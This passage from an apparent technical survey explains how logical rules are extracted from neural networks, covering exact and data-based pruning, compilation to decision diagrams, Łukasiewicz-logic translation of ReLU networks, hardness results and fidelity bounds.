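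A second backward pass starts from this shorter list. The output now mentions only g1, and g1 mentions only h1 and h2. The extractor therefore deletes g2, h3 and h4, leaving three of the seven hidden neurons. Another forward pass changes nothing, so the procedure stops. Substituting the remaining formulas gives x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3) ∨ (x3 ∧ x4), which has five conditions, or four if the extractor takes out the shared x3:

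> x1 ∨ (x3 ∧ (x2 ∨ x4))

This agrees with the original network on all 16 inputs.

The forward pass removes g2 while the extractor is still in the second hidden layer, whereas DeepRED's merge would find this contradiction only at the inputs. In a deeper network, this early removal keeps the impossible combination out of every later expression.

If the check for impossible combinations is complete, the extractor needs only one forward pass. Deleting other neurons doesn't change the function that a remaining neuron computes, so a second forward pass would find no new constants. Only the backward pass is worth repeating, because the forward pass removes mentions of neurons, which can leave more of them unused. More rounds can help if the check has a time limit, since shorter expressions are easier to check. The procedure always stops, because every round except the last deletes at least one neuron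 or entry.

### Finding the constants

*Specialized Neural Network Pruning for Boolean Abstractions* (Briscoe, Rague and colleagues, 2021) describes much the same operations, but turns the network into a Boolean graph, a diagram of connected logical operations, rather than decision lists.

The first test for constants uses only the weights. For a neuron with binary inputs, the smallest possible sum is the sum of its negative weights, and the largest is the sum of its positive weights. The neuron is always 1 if the smallest sum reaches the threshold, and always 0 if the largest sum doesn't. The test takes time proportional to the number of weights. For h3, the smallest sum and the threshold are both 0, so the test finds that h3 is always 1.

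Briscoe and colleagues then substitute each constant into the next layer. With h3 = 1, the condition for g1 becomes 2h1 + h2 + 1 ≥ 2, or 2h1 + h2 ≥ 1. Substituting one constant can produce another. For example, a neuron that turns on when h1 + h3 ≥ 1 is not constant by the weight test, but substituting h3 = 1 reduces its condition to h1 ≥ 0, which always holds.

The weight test doesn't detect that g2 is constant. It treats h2 and h4 as if they could take any combination of values, so their sum appears to range from 0 to 2, which includes the threshold of 2. To detect the constant, the extractor needs information about how the neurons in the layer below are related.

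Briscoe and colleagues call logical relations between neurons in the same layer "shared logic". If a layer has three neurons and the first always equals the OR of the other two, only four of the eight combinations of values can occur. In the worked network, only six of the first hidden layer's 16 combinations occur, because h3 is always 1 and h2 and h4 are never both 1.

Their forward traversal collects these relations as it describes each layer. They warn that looking for the relations may bring diminishing returns, and for most uses they recommend a reverse traversal, which skips neurons that don't matter. The reverse traversal follows a quick forward pass that looks only for constants. Their best methods for describing a neuron take time proportional to about 2^(n/2) for n inputs, so removing constant inputs can save a lot of time. If 10 of 40 inputs are constant, removing them lowers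 the exponent from 20 to 15 and makes the bound 32 times smaller.

Liu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient check can find every neuron whose output is constant, even in networks with only two hidden neurons. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a given total. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the total 11, one hidden neuron, a, is 1 when 3x1 + 5x2 + 9x3 ≥ 11, and the other, b, is 1 when the same sum is at least 12. The output is 1 when a − b ≥ 1, which happens only if the sum is exactly 11. The eight possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17, so the output is always 0. With a total of 12, it would be 1 for x1 = x3 = 1 and x2 = 0.

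Eight sums are easy to check, but 50 numbers have over a quadrillion subsets. An extractor that could always detect a constant output quickly could also solve every subset sum problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do when the numbers are large.

An incomplete check doesn't reduce fidelity, because if the extractor overlooks a constant, the expression is longer than necessary but still correct. The extractor can therefore use the weight test everywhere, look for obvious contradictions such as x4 ∧ ¬x4, and give harder questions to a solver with a time limit.

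### Pruning justified only by data

An extractor can also run examples through the network and treat a neuron as constant if its value never or hardly ever changes across them. This often removes more neurons, but the resulting rules may give different outputs from the network. Each exact operation has an approximate version like this, based on examples.

| Operation | Exact if | Data-based version |
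|---|---|---|
| Delete a neuron | no retained expression mentions it | deleting it changes few answers on the examples |
| Replace a neuron with a constant | it has that value on every possible input | it has that value on all or nearly all examples |
| Merge two neurons | they agree on every possible input | they agree on all or nearly all examples |
| Delete a premise | no possible input satisfies it | no example satisfies it |

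In the worked network, h2 is 0 on 12 of the 16 inputs. Forcing it to 0 everywhere leaves

> x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3)

with three conditions. The only input on which this differs from the network is x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1, so fidelity over all 16 inputs is 15/16, or 93.75%. The replacement gives h2 the wrong value on four inputs, but h1 is 1 on three of them, so y is 1 there anyway.

Replacing neurons with constants can change the answer only on inputs where at least one of those neurons had a value different from its constant. If the extractor replaces one neuron with the value it has on 95% of examples, fidelity across all the examples is at least 95%. If it replaces ten such neurons, fidelity is only guaranteed to be at least 50%, because each constant might be wrong on a different 5% of examples. The worked example shows that the actual loss of fidelity can be much smaller than this bound.

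The three-condition rule in that example has a measured fidelity of 100% if the one input it gets wrong never appears in the data. If 40% of later cases have that input, fidelity falls to 60%.

More examples reduce this risk but can't eliminate it. If a neuron is 0 on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, we can be 95% confident that it is 1 on less than about 0.3% of inputs from the same source. This is good enough for a summary of typical behaviour, but an auditor may be looking for those rare cases, and data-based pruning can remove the neuron that responds to them.

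Briscoe and colleagues' approximate test uses weights instead of data. It calculates the highest and lowest possible values of a sigmoid neuron. If these differ by no more than a chosen limit of up to 0.5, it replaces the neuron with a constant, the sigmoid of its average sum. This test produces more constants than the exact weight test, and they can lie between 0 and 1.

The result can differ considerably from the rounded network. If h2 were a sigmoid neuron with the sum x3 + x4 − 2, its values would range from 0.12 to 0.5, a difference of 0.38. A test with a limit of 0.5 would replace the neuron with the constant 0.27, although the rounded neuron computes x3 ∧ x4. Multiplying all of the neuron's weights and its threshold by ten would leave the rounded neuron unchanged but raise the difference to almost 0.5, so a test with a limit of 0.4 would then keep the neuron.

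### Removing inputs before extraction

RxREN, which Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar introduced in 2012, prunes the network's inputs before it extracts any rules. It leaves out one input at a time from the trained network and counts how many examples the network misclassifies. It removes the inputs whose absence causes few errors, as long as accuracy stays acceptable, and builds rules from the rest. This step works on the inputs, although Lal and Mithal describe RxREN as pruning for significant hidden neurons.

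Leaving out an input has the same effect as setting it to 0. In the worked network, this changes the following numbers of answers.

| Input set to 0 | Remaining formula | Answers changed, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | x3 ∧ (x2 ∨ x4) | 5 |
| x2 | x1 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4) | 1 |
| x3 | x1 | 3 |
| x4 | x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3) | 1 |

Removing x4 makes h2 constant, so the result is the same as forcing h2 to 0. Inputs x2 and x4 each seem to matter little, but removing both leaves only x1 and changes three answers. As in the tomato network, testing one part at a time can underestimate the effect of removing several. An extractor should therefore measure the errors again after each removal.

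RxREN counts errors against the true labels, so it may remove an input that affects the network's answers without affecting its accuracy much. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know whether the network uses a sensitive attribute. The benefit is that the extractor does not have to process the removed input in any layer. DeepRED can use the same pruning step before it trains its trees.

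Other methods also prune connections. *NeuroRule* (2017) gives an example of a pruned network with seven inputs, three hidden neurons, two outputs and 17 connections. Even this network was hard to express directly as rules, so the method first groups each hidden neuron's values into a small number of levels. According to Lal and Mithal, FERNN encourages small weights during training on connections that matter little, which makes them easier to prune later.

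### Networks made of logic gates

Researchers have recently applied the same exact operations to much larger networks, mainly to make them run fast on hardware. In these *Boolean networks*, each neuron is a logic gate that usually reads two values and computes one of the 16 Boolean functions of them. The gates already have logical descriptions, so they can be pruned without first extracting rules from weights.

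Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, use a backward pass. It starts with a queue of all the output gates and takes them one at a time:

- If the gate always outputs 0 or 1, the algorithm connects whatever reads it to a single shared constant.
- If the gate only copies or negates one of its inputs, the algorithm bypasses it and adds that input's gate to the queue. Any negation moves into the gates that read it.
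- Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the gate and adds both of its inputs to the queue.

Gates that never enter the queue don't affect the output, so the algorithm drops them. The table gives the number of gates before pruning and the number of operations left afterwards. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | Before | After | Reduction |
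|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 260,000 | 130,000 | 50% |
| MNIST, medium | 520,000 | 251,000 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, tiny | 145,000 | 85,200 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 291,000 | 163,000 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 582,000 | 319,000 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 2,330,000 | 1,080,000 | 54% |

These reductions don't lower accuracy, because the pruned network computes the same function. The paper's main result, up to 47 times fewer operations, comes from a separate comparison between the small MNIST network and a different type of network, after pruning both.

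Some of the removed gates were in use. Six of the 16 gate types are constants, copies or negations, so if all types were equally common, removing these alone would cut the count by 37.5%. The networks in the table are convolutional and begin training with every gate weighted heavily towards copying an input. However, Wang and colleagues found reductions of 42% to 45% on CIFAR-10 for networks that didn't start this way.

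The algorithm recognises constants only by gate type and has no forward pass, so a gate that computes the AND of some value and a constant 0 stays in the count. The algorithm also can't detect that a gate like g2 in the worked network is always 0. Wang and colleagues deliberately keep this step simple because the software that lays out the final circuit simplifies it further.

The largest pruned network still has over a million operations, far too many to read. Pruning also can't reduce it to a few output expressions, because each class has thousands of output gates and the network predicts the class whose gates output the most 1s. In the small CIFAR-10 network, for example, the last layer has 80,000 gates, or 8,000 per class.

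### Merging equivalent gates

Kresse, Yu and Lampert (2025), in *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks*, also delete gates whose outputs are unused, and then look for duplicates. Two gates in the same layer are equivalent if they give the same value on every possible input to the network. The extractor can delete one and connect everything that used its output to the other.

Kresse and colleagues prove that if two gates always have the same value, replacing one with the other never changes the output. The replacement leaves every value in the next layer unchanged, and therefore every value in each later layer, including the output. The same argument justifies replacing a neuron that is always 0 or 1 with that constant.

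To test whether two gates are equivalent, they use a SAT solver, a program that searches for an input that makes a formula true. Here the formula is true when the two gates have different values, so if no input satisfies it, the gates are equivalent.

A layer of 12,000 gates has about 72 million pairs, so Kresse and colleagues first simplify each gate's expression and group the gates by the variables that remain. The solver then compares only gates in the same group. If the grouping separated two equivalent gates, the network would keep a duplicate but still be correct. In their experiments, the shortcut led to the same decisions as checking every pair.

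They tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of three layers, each with 12,000 gates. Training determined the connections for only the first layer in some networks, and for two or all three layers in others. The remaining connections were random.

| Layers with learned connections | Gates after deleting unused ones | Gates after merging duplicates | Further reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,058 | 31,897 | 0.5% |
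| 2 | 33,575 | 31,774 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 35,514 | 31,436 | 11.5% |

Each row describes one training run. Learning more of the connections left fewer unused gates but created more duplicates, and all three networks ended up almost the same size. How many gates an extractor can remove by merging duplicates therefore depends on how the network was trained.

The equivalence check covers every pattern of 0s and 1s at the inputs, including patterns that can't occur. Kresse and colleagues encode each pixel value with ten thresholds, so a pixel's input for a high threshold can't be 1 while its input for a lower threshold is 0. Two gates that differ only on such patterns are duplicates in practice, but the solver keeps both.

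The tomato network has the same problem. Its neurons n1 and n2 give the same output for all six possible tomatoes, but for an input that was yellow, medium and big at once, n2 would turn on and n1 would not. To merge them, the extractor has to give the solver the constraint that each tomato has exactly one colour and one size. The merge is then exact for every possible tomato.

Kresse and colleagues also tried two data-based methods. One replaces a gate with a constant if it has the same value on at least a chosen share of the training examples, such as 95%. The other merges gates whose values on the training examples are strongly correlated. Merging preserved accuracy better. It reduced a network from 9,000 gates to about 4,500, and the smaller network was as accurate as one of the same size trained from scratch. They measured accuracy on the true labels, so their results don't show how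 often the pruned network's outputs matched the original's.

### Pruning rules for predicting events

*What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) uses similar operations to extract rules for predicting the next event in a sequence, such as a customer's next purchase. Its network, RULES, has two hidden layers. Neurons in the first layer represent conditions, such as "the customer bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago", and neurons in the second represent premises made up of these conditions. When a premise holds, it adds a score to each possible next event, and the network predicts the event with the highest total.

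Before reading off the rules, Bauerschmidt and colleagues run the data through the network and remove neurons that are always on or always off. The effect depends on the layer:

| Neuron | Always off | Always on |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | delete every premise that contains it | delete it from every premise |
| Premise | delete it | add its scores to the network's fixed starting scores |

They also merge premises with the same conditions by adding their scores. Each premise contributes to the total, so deleting a duplicate without transferring its scores would change the predictions.

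Removing neurons that are always on or always off is guaranteed to preserve the predictions only on the data used for the check. Bauerschmidt and colleagues note that one can also remove neurons that are on or off nearly all the time, if small changes in behaviour are acceptable. Another of their steps, removing redundant conditions, is exact on any data. For example, if a premise requires a computer case bought 3 to 15 days ago and also one bought 1 to 43 days ago, the second condition can be dropped because the first implies it.

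A later step replaces two overlapping periods with their intersection. For example, "event v happened 1 to 5 days ago" and "event v happened 3 to 7 days ago" might become "event v happened 3 to 5 days ago". This isn't equivalent to the original pair, because if v happened once 1 day ago and once 7 days ago, both original conditions hold but the new one doesn't. Bauerschmidt and colleagues make the change only if the new condition holds in every training case where the original rule applied and predicted correctly. The rule may therefore stop applying in cases where it was wrong, which can improve accuracy but reduces fidelity to the original network.

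As a check, they trained RULES on ten datasets of random events, with nothing to learn, and the extraction returned no rules. On five real datasets, the final models had between 26 and 77 rules. For these models, they put the refined premises back into the network and retrained its output layer, so the rules describe the retrained network.

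## Networks that can be converted exactly, and the cost of doing so

Exact pruning preserves a network's answers only if the description of each neuron was exact. Whether such descriptions exist depends on what the neurons output and what the rule language can express. Boolean logic is enough for a network with binary inputs and threshold neurons. ReLU neurons output numbers, so an exact description has to include arithmetic or use a logic with truth values between 0 and 1. Exact descriptions are usually large or take a long time to compute. Constraining the network during training to keep its description short can make the network less accurate.

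### Compiling a binary network

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) converts a network with binary inputs and threshold neurons in three steps.

The first step turns each neuron into an *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD), a flowchart that tests one input at a time, always in the same order, and ends at 0 or 1. Its branches can rejoin, unlike those of a decision tree. For "at least 5 of 9", only the number of 1s so far matters, so branches with the same count after the same number of tests lead to the same next test. The diagram has 25 tests, while the DNF has 126 premises.

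For n inputs, the number of tests grows at most in proportion to 2^(n/2). If the weights and threshold are integers, it also grows at most in proportion to n·W, where W is the sum of their absolute values. The second bound is much lower for a neuron with many inputs and small weights.

The second step connects the diagrams the way the neurons are connected. An OBDD is also a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, so the result is one large circuit whose size is the sum of the sizes of its parts. The circuit is exact and takes little work to build, but because it is a form of shared expressions, it does not show contradictions between neurons.

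The third step converts the circuit into a *sentential decision diagram* (SDD). Two properties of SDDs make questions about the network quick to answer:

- *Decomposability.* The parts joined by an AND have no variables in common, so the AND can be true whenever each part can be true separately. The neuron g2 in the worked network lacks this property. Its parts x3 ∧ x4 and x2 ∧ ¬x4 can each be true, but they share x4 and are never true together.
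- *Determinism.* The parts joined by an OR are never true together, so a program can count the satisfying inputs by adding. In x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3), the parts hold for four and two of the eight inputs, but one input satisfies both, so the total is five. In x1 ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3), the counts are four and one, and adding them gives the right answer.

A program can then check whether the network ever outputs 1, or count the inputs for which it does, in time proportional to the size of the SDD.

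This third step is the one that can grow exponentially even when every neuron is simple. Joining two SDDs of sizes s and t with AND or OR takes time proportional to s·t. One such operation is practical, but a network needs many, and each can multiply the size of the result. If ten operations in a row each joined the result so far to an SDD of size 10, and each new size were the product of the two sizes joined, a starting size of 10 would become 100 billion.

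Shi and colleagues tested the method on 16 × 16 black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Their networks had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small neuron at many places in the image, and one output neuron. No neuron had more than nine inputs. They trained the networks with sigmoid neurons and then replaced these with threshold neurons, so the SDDs are exact for the altered networks.

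One network classified images of 0s and 1s with 98.74% accuracy, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes. That is too many to read as a list of rules, but a program can search the SDD for the smallest set of pixels that guarantees the network's classification of an image. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough, regardless of the other 253. When Shi and colleagues kept those three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1, the network still classified the image as a 0, a weakness that accuracy on test images does not reveal.

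They also trained two networks of the same design to tell 1s from 2s, starting from different random weights.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Pixel changes needed to flip the answer, average over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| The same, average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| The same, for the most robust possible image | 27 | 13 |

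The average in the third row covers 2²⁵⁶ possible images, too many for any program to list. The SDD makes it computable because it allows counting images without listing them. In this comparison, the network with the smaller description was also more fragile.

The first step becomes the bottleneck when a neuron has many inputs and precise weights. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons that read all 256 pixels, then rounded the weights before building the diagram. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but the diagram describes the rounded neuron rather than the original.

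### ReLU networks with categorical inputs

NN2Rules, Lal and Mithal's 2022 algorithm, extracts exact rule lists from ReLU networks whose inputs are all categorical. It relies on a ReLU neuron being a linear function of the inputs within each of a limited number of cases, so each rule comes with a linear function. In the tomato network, for example, if the colour is red, then n2 equals medium + big.

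At each layer, NN2Rules combines the rules of the neurons below, adds their linear functions using the weights, and splits any case in which the sum changes sign. The sign of the output gives the class. Every step is exact, but p neurons with n rules each give nᵖ combinations, so ten neurons with 20 rules each would give about ten trillion.

Lal and Mithal avoid most of these combinations by making every rule test the features in the same order. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and combining them gives the longer rule. In the example, this leaves at most 200 combined rules before any further splitting. However, each rule has to test all the features that come earlier in the order, even those that make no difference.

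### Extraction into Łukasiewicz logic

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) allows each input to be any number between 0 and 1 and uses Łukasiewicz logic, whose truth values cover the same range.

| Operation | Definition | Value for x = 0.6, y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| x ⊕ y (OR) | min(1, x + y) | 1 |
| x ⊙ y (AND) | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.3 |
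| ¬x (NOT) | 1 − x | 0.4 |

If x and y are each 0 or 1, these are the ordinary Boolean operations. Some Boolean simplifications also hold for values in between. An extractor can still delete contradictions, because x ⊙ ¬x is always 0, but it can't delete duplicates, because 0.6 ⊙ 0.6 is 0.2, not 0.6. Repeating a variable gives it a larger weight, and six copies of x joined by ⊙ give max(0, 6x − 5).

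The basic method requires integer weights and biases, and an output that stays between 0 and 1. It has three steps:

1. Replace each ReLU with a clipped version, written σ, which turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. If a neuron's sum t can exceed 1, use several copies. For sums up to 3, ReLU(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2).
2. Write a formula for each clipped neuron.
3. Substitute the formulas layer by layer.

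The second step lowers one weight at a time. Let f be the neuron's weighted sum including its bias, and suppose that x1 has a positive weight. Let g = f − x1, which is the same sum with that weight lowered by 1. Then

> σ(f) = (σ(g) ⊕ x1) ⊙ σ(g + 1)

If g is between 0 and 1, then σ(g + 1) is 1, and the right-hand side is min(1, g + x1), as required. If g is between −1 and 0, then σ(g) is 0, and the right-hand side is x1 ⊙ (g + 1) = max(0, g + x1). If g is outside the range from −1 to 1, both sides are 1 or both are 0.

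If the weight is negative, the extractor first rewrites σ(f) as ¬σ(1 − f), which reverses the sign of every weight. It stops with the constant 1 when f is at least 1 for every input, and with the constant 0 when f is at most 0 for every input.

Zhang and Bölcskei work through the neuron σ(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1):

- Lowering the weight of x1 gives (σ(−x2 + x3 − 1) ⊕ x1) ⊙ σ(−x2 + x3). The sum −x2 + x3 − 1 is never above 0, so this simplifies to x1 ⊙ σ(−x2 + x3).
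- The weight of x2 is negative, so σ(−x2 + x3) becomes ¬σ(x2 − x3 + 1).
- Lowering the weight of x2 turns σ(x2 − x3 + 1) into (σ(1 − x3) ⊕ x2) ⊙ σ(2 − x3). Here σ(1 − x3) is ¬x3, and σ(2 − x3) is always 1.

The result is

> x1 ⊙ ¬(¬x3 ⊕ x2)

For x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.2 and x3 = 0.8, the neuron outputs 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. In the formula, ¬x3 ⊕ x2 is 0.4, its negation is 0.6, and 0.9 ⊙ 0.6 is also 0.5.

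Larger weights make the formula longer. The clipped neuron σ(2x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) agrees with the threshold neuron 2x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 when its inputs are 0 or 1. The recursion describes it as

> ((((x2 ⊙ x3) ⊕ x1) ⊙ (x2 ⊕ x3)) ⊕ x1) ⊙ (x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ x3)

Inputs appear nine times in this formula, compared with three in x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3), because it must also be correct for every value between 0 and 1. Each use of the recursion creates two smaller problems, so a fully written-out formula can grow exponentially with the sum of the weights. But many of these problems are identical, because only k + 1 different biases can occur after k steps. If each repeated expression is stored once and reused, the formula's size grows only with the square of that sum.

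Zhang and Bölcskei prefer to stop before the third step and keep each neuron's formula in its place in the network. Their example is two networks that compute the same function with different numbers of hidden neurons. Full substitution turns both into six copies of x1 joined by ⊙, so only the placement of the brackets still distinguishes the networks.

Their main theorem states that two networks satisfying a mild technical condition compute the same function on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one network's formula into the other's. For example, the axioms reduce (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)) to x ⊙ y, which removes a branch of the network that always outputs 0. The theorem guarantees that such a derivation exists, but not that it is short or easy to find. The theorem also holds for fractional weights if the logic has operations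 for division, and for arbitrary real weights if it has multiplication by constants.

Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, drop the requirement that the network's values lie between 0 and 1. They prove that ReLU networks with rational weights and biases have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic, which adds a constant for every rational number between 0 and 1 to Łukasiewicz logic. The match is only up to scaling, because translating a network into a formula requires shrinking a range such as −k to k to fit between 0 and 1. Translating a formula into a network needs no scaling.

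The constants matter because an ordinary Łukasiewicz formula gives only 0 or 1 when all its inputs are 0 or 1. So no such formula can output ½ for every input, although a network can do so with a single bias. The theorem covers only what the formulas can express and doesn't address their length.

### Training networks to be readable

A designer can avoid long formulas by restricting the weights during training. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* pushes the weights towards −1, 0 and 1. A clipped neuron with p positive weights is then an AND if its bias is 1 − p, and an OR if its bias equals the number of negative weights. The neuron σ(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1) has two positive weights and a bias of −1, so it is the AND x1 ⊙ ¬x2 ⊙ x3 and can be converted without recursion. The neuron σ(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) fits neither pattern.

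The best-known result in the paper comes from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots. The formula extracted from one network, ¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour), classified 97.2% of test cases correctly. It describes its network exactly and is the only formula in the paper's experiments that needed no approximation. But it came from one of ten training runs, whose average accuracy was 71.4%.

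The paper attributes the remaining 2.8% of cases to noise in the labels, which is doubtful. In the standard definition of MONK-3, a robot belongs to the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. Twelve of the 432 test robots, or 2.8%, meet only the second condition. The network therefore probably missed part of the rule, and the formula reproduces that mistake.

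Accuracy was lower on the other problems. The best of the paper's three training methods averaged 60.0% on MONK-1, 70.4% on MONK-2, 60.7% on heart disease and 66.8% on mushrooms. On a different version of the mushroom data, Liu and colleagues obtained 99.7% with a short rule extracted from ordinary sigmoid networks. One heart disease run produced a formula that used five of the 22 features and was 85% accurate, but its training method averaged 60.0% on that problem.

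In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) build a network (NLN) whose neurons compute logical operations. A layer of ANDs is followed by a layer of ORs, so the network has the form of a DNF. During training, each weight of an AND is a number between −1 and 1. A weight of 0.8 means that the AND requires the condition with 80% probability, and −0.8 means that it requires the condition's negation with the same probability.

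After training, an algorithm sets each weight in turn to 0 or to the nearer of −1 and 1, whichever gives the lower error on the training data. It then deletes weights that don't help. The final rules describe the network after these changes.

Perreault and colleagues compare NLN with RRL, a similar network that adds up weighted rules at the output, and with XGBoost, which builds a collection of decision trees too large to read as rules. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model finds.

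| Data | F1, NLN | F1, RRL | F1, XGBoost | Rules, NLN | Rules, RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 8 | 314 |
| Chess endgames | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 9 | 462 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 7 | 35 |
| Wine | 94.4 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 29 | 39 |
| MONK-2 | 79.2 | 95.3 | 87.9 | 19 | 101 |
| Adult | 65.4 | 80.3 | 70.5 | 69 | 2,855 |
| Balance scale | 57.5 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 94 | 692 |

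On tic-tac-toe, NLN found exactly the eight winning lines. It lost almost no accuracy on chess and kidney disease, but scored 15 to 16 points below RRL on the last three problems. The balance scale has no short logical rule, since the answer depends on comparing weight times distance on the two sides. MONK-2 has a short rule with 15 premises, but NLN recovered only 53% of them. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from training difficulties, which Perreault and colleagues attribute to gradients that become too small to learn from.

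Training can also produce different rules that are equally accurate. In one run on tic-tac-toe, the network replaced the two diagonal wins with the rule that X wins if a diagonal contains no O.

### Why no exact method is fast on every network

Liu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever outputs 1. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause is an OR of up to three variables or negated variables. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly.

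The proof builds one hidden neuron per clause. For x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3, the neuron turns on when x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0. The sum is below 0 only if x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, which is the only case where the clause is false. In general, a plain variable gets weight 1, a negated variable gets weight −1, and the threshold is 1 minus the number of negations. The output neuron gives every hidden neuron a weight of 1 and turns on only when all of them are on. The network therefore outputs 1 for some input exactly when all the clauses can be true together, so a fast test for whether a network can output 1 would also be a fast test for 3SAT.

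This network has small weights but may need many hidden neurons. To prove that constant neurons are hard to detect, Liu and colleagues use the subset sum network described earlier, which has only two hidden neurons but may need very large weights. Limiting the number of hidden neurons therefore doesn't by itself make the problem easy.

The problem is manageable when the network has few hidden neurons and small weights. For two hidden neurons, Liu and colleagues fill in a table with one entry for each input and each pair of amounts still needed to reach the two thresholds. With 50 inputs and thresholds of 100, the table has about 500,000 entries, compared with over a quadrillion possible combinations of input values. But each additional hidden neuron multiplies the table's size by that neuron's threshold, so ten neurons with thresholds of 100 would make it far too large.

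These proofs explain why the blow-up in compiling binary networks is unavoidable in the worst case. With an exact DNF, one can tell at once whether the output is ever 1 by looking for a premise without a contradiction, and with an SDD one can tell almost as quickly. A method that always produced either of them in polynomial time would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time. The joined circuit of the second step is quick to build because building it doesn't require determining whether the output is ever 1.

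### Checking a rule that has already been extracted

Verifying a finished rule is no easier in general, since Wurm showed that it is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample proves a rule wrong. For a ReLU network, a list of the neurons active on that counterexample is enough, because the network is linear wherever those same neurons are active, and a standard algorithm can find a suitable input there. No known kind of proof is comparably short for every correct rule.

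Wurm's proof for ReLU networks uses the simple rule that if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1. Checking it is hard because the network encodes a 3SAT problem. Wurm's proof for Boolean networks works with any network and puts a difficult formula in the rule's premise, so it doesn't show that short rules are hard to check. Liu and colleagues' construction does show this, because it uses the short rule "the output is always 0".

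Wurm also proves a limit on rules for numerical outputs. If a ReLU network obeys a finite set of rules that allows only one output for each input, the network must compute a constant. If its output varied, it would vary within some small box of inputs where each premise holds everywhere or nowhere. Rearranging the outputs slightly inside that box would break no rule, so the rules would allow more than one output for some inputs, contrary to the assumption.

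This limit doesn't apply to rules that predict a class. NN2Rules also avoids it, because its rules contain linear functions.

### What hardness means for trained networks

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, unless P = NP. But the networks in the proofs have weights chosen to encode a puzzle, and training might rarely produce such networks. One of the digit networks had 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, yet its SDD had only 203 nodes. But its neurons had at most nine inputs each, and the same researchers' software could not handle a single neuron with 256 inputs and five-digit weights. Neither case shows how a larger trained network would behave.

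Hardness is also separate from the length of the rules. Deciding whether parity is ever 1 is easy, but the number of premises in its DNF doubles with each additional input, and would do so even if P = NP.

Worst-case hardness may not matter for small networks. If a network has 20 binary inputs, an auditor can run it on all roughly one million input combinations and check each output against the rules.

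## How faithful and how large the extracted rules are

Exact conversion is practical only for small networks and a few special types. For other networks, extractors learn rules from recorded activations, and these rules agree with the network on only some inputs. Since 2016, several groups have measured how often the rules and the network agree and how many rules this takes. A simple inequality also limits the combined error from separate layers.

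### How errors add up

In a layer-by-layer method such as DeepRED, the extractor learns one set of rules for the output and one for each condition on a hidden neuron. Suppose that each set, when given the true values in the layer below, is wrong on some share of inputs. Call this share ε₀ for the output and ε₁ to εₖ for the k conditions. After substitution, the combined rules disagree with the network on at most

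> ε₀ + ε₁ + … + εₖ

of the inputs.

To prove this, take an input on which every set of rules is correct. The rules for the first hidden layer test the network's inputs, so they give every condition on that layer its true value. The rules for the second layer then start from true values and also produce true values, and the same holds for each later layer up to the output. The combined rules can therefore disagree with the network only on inputs where at least one set is wrong. The share of such inputs is at most the sum of the sets' error rates, and it equals that sum when no two sets are wrong on the same input.

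For example, suppose the rules for the output use five conditions on the second hidden layer, and the rules for those five conditions use 12 different conditions on the first. That makes 18 sets of rules, one for the output and one for each condition. If each set is wrong on 1% of inputs, the combined rules disagree with the network on at most 18%, so fidelity is at least 82%. With 100 such sets, the upper bound on disagreement would be 100%, so it would not guarantee any fidelity.

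Actual disagreement is often much lower than the bound. Several sets may be wrong on the same inputs, such as those near a boundary between classes, and the bound counts these inputs more than once. Many errors also don't affect the output. For the earlier premise with three conditions, each wrong on a different 2% of inputs, the bound is 6%, but an error in one condition changes the premise's value only when the other two conditions hold. If each of them holds half the time, independently of the rest, one error in four matters and the premise is wrong on about 1.5% of inputs.

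For parity, a single error in any layer reaches the output unless another error cancels it, because changing one input of an XOR always changes its result.

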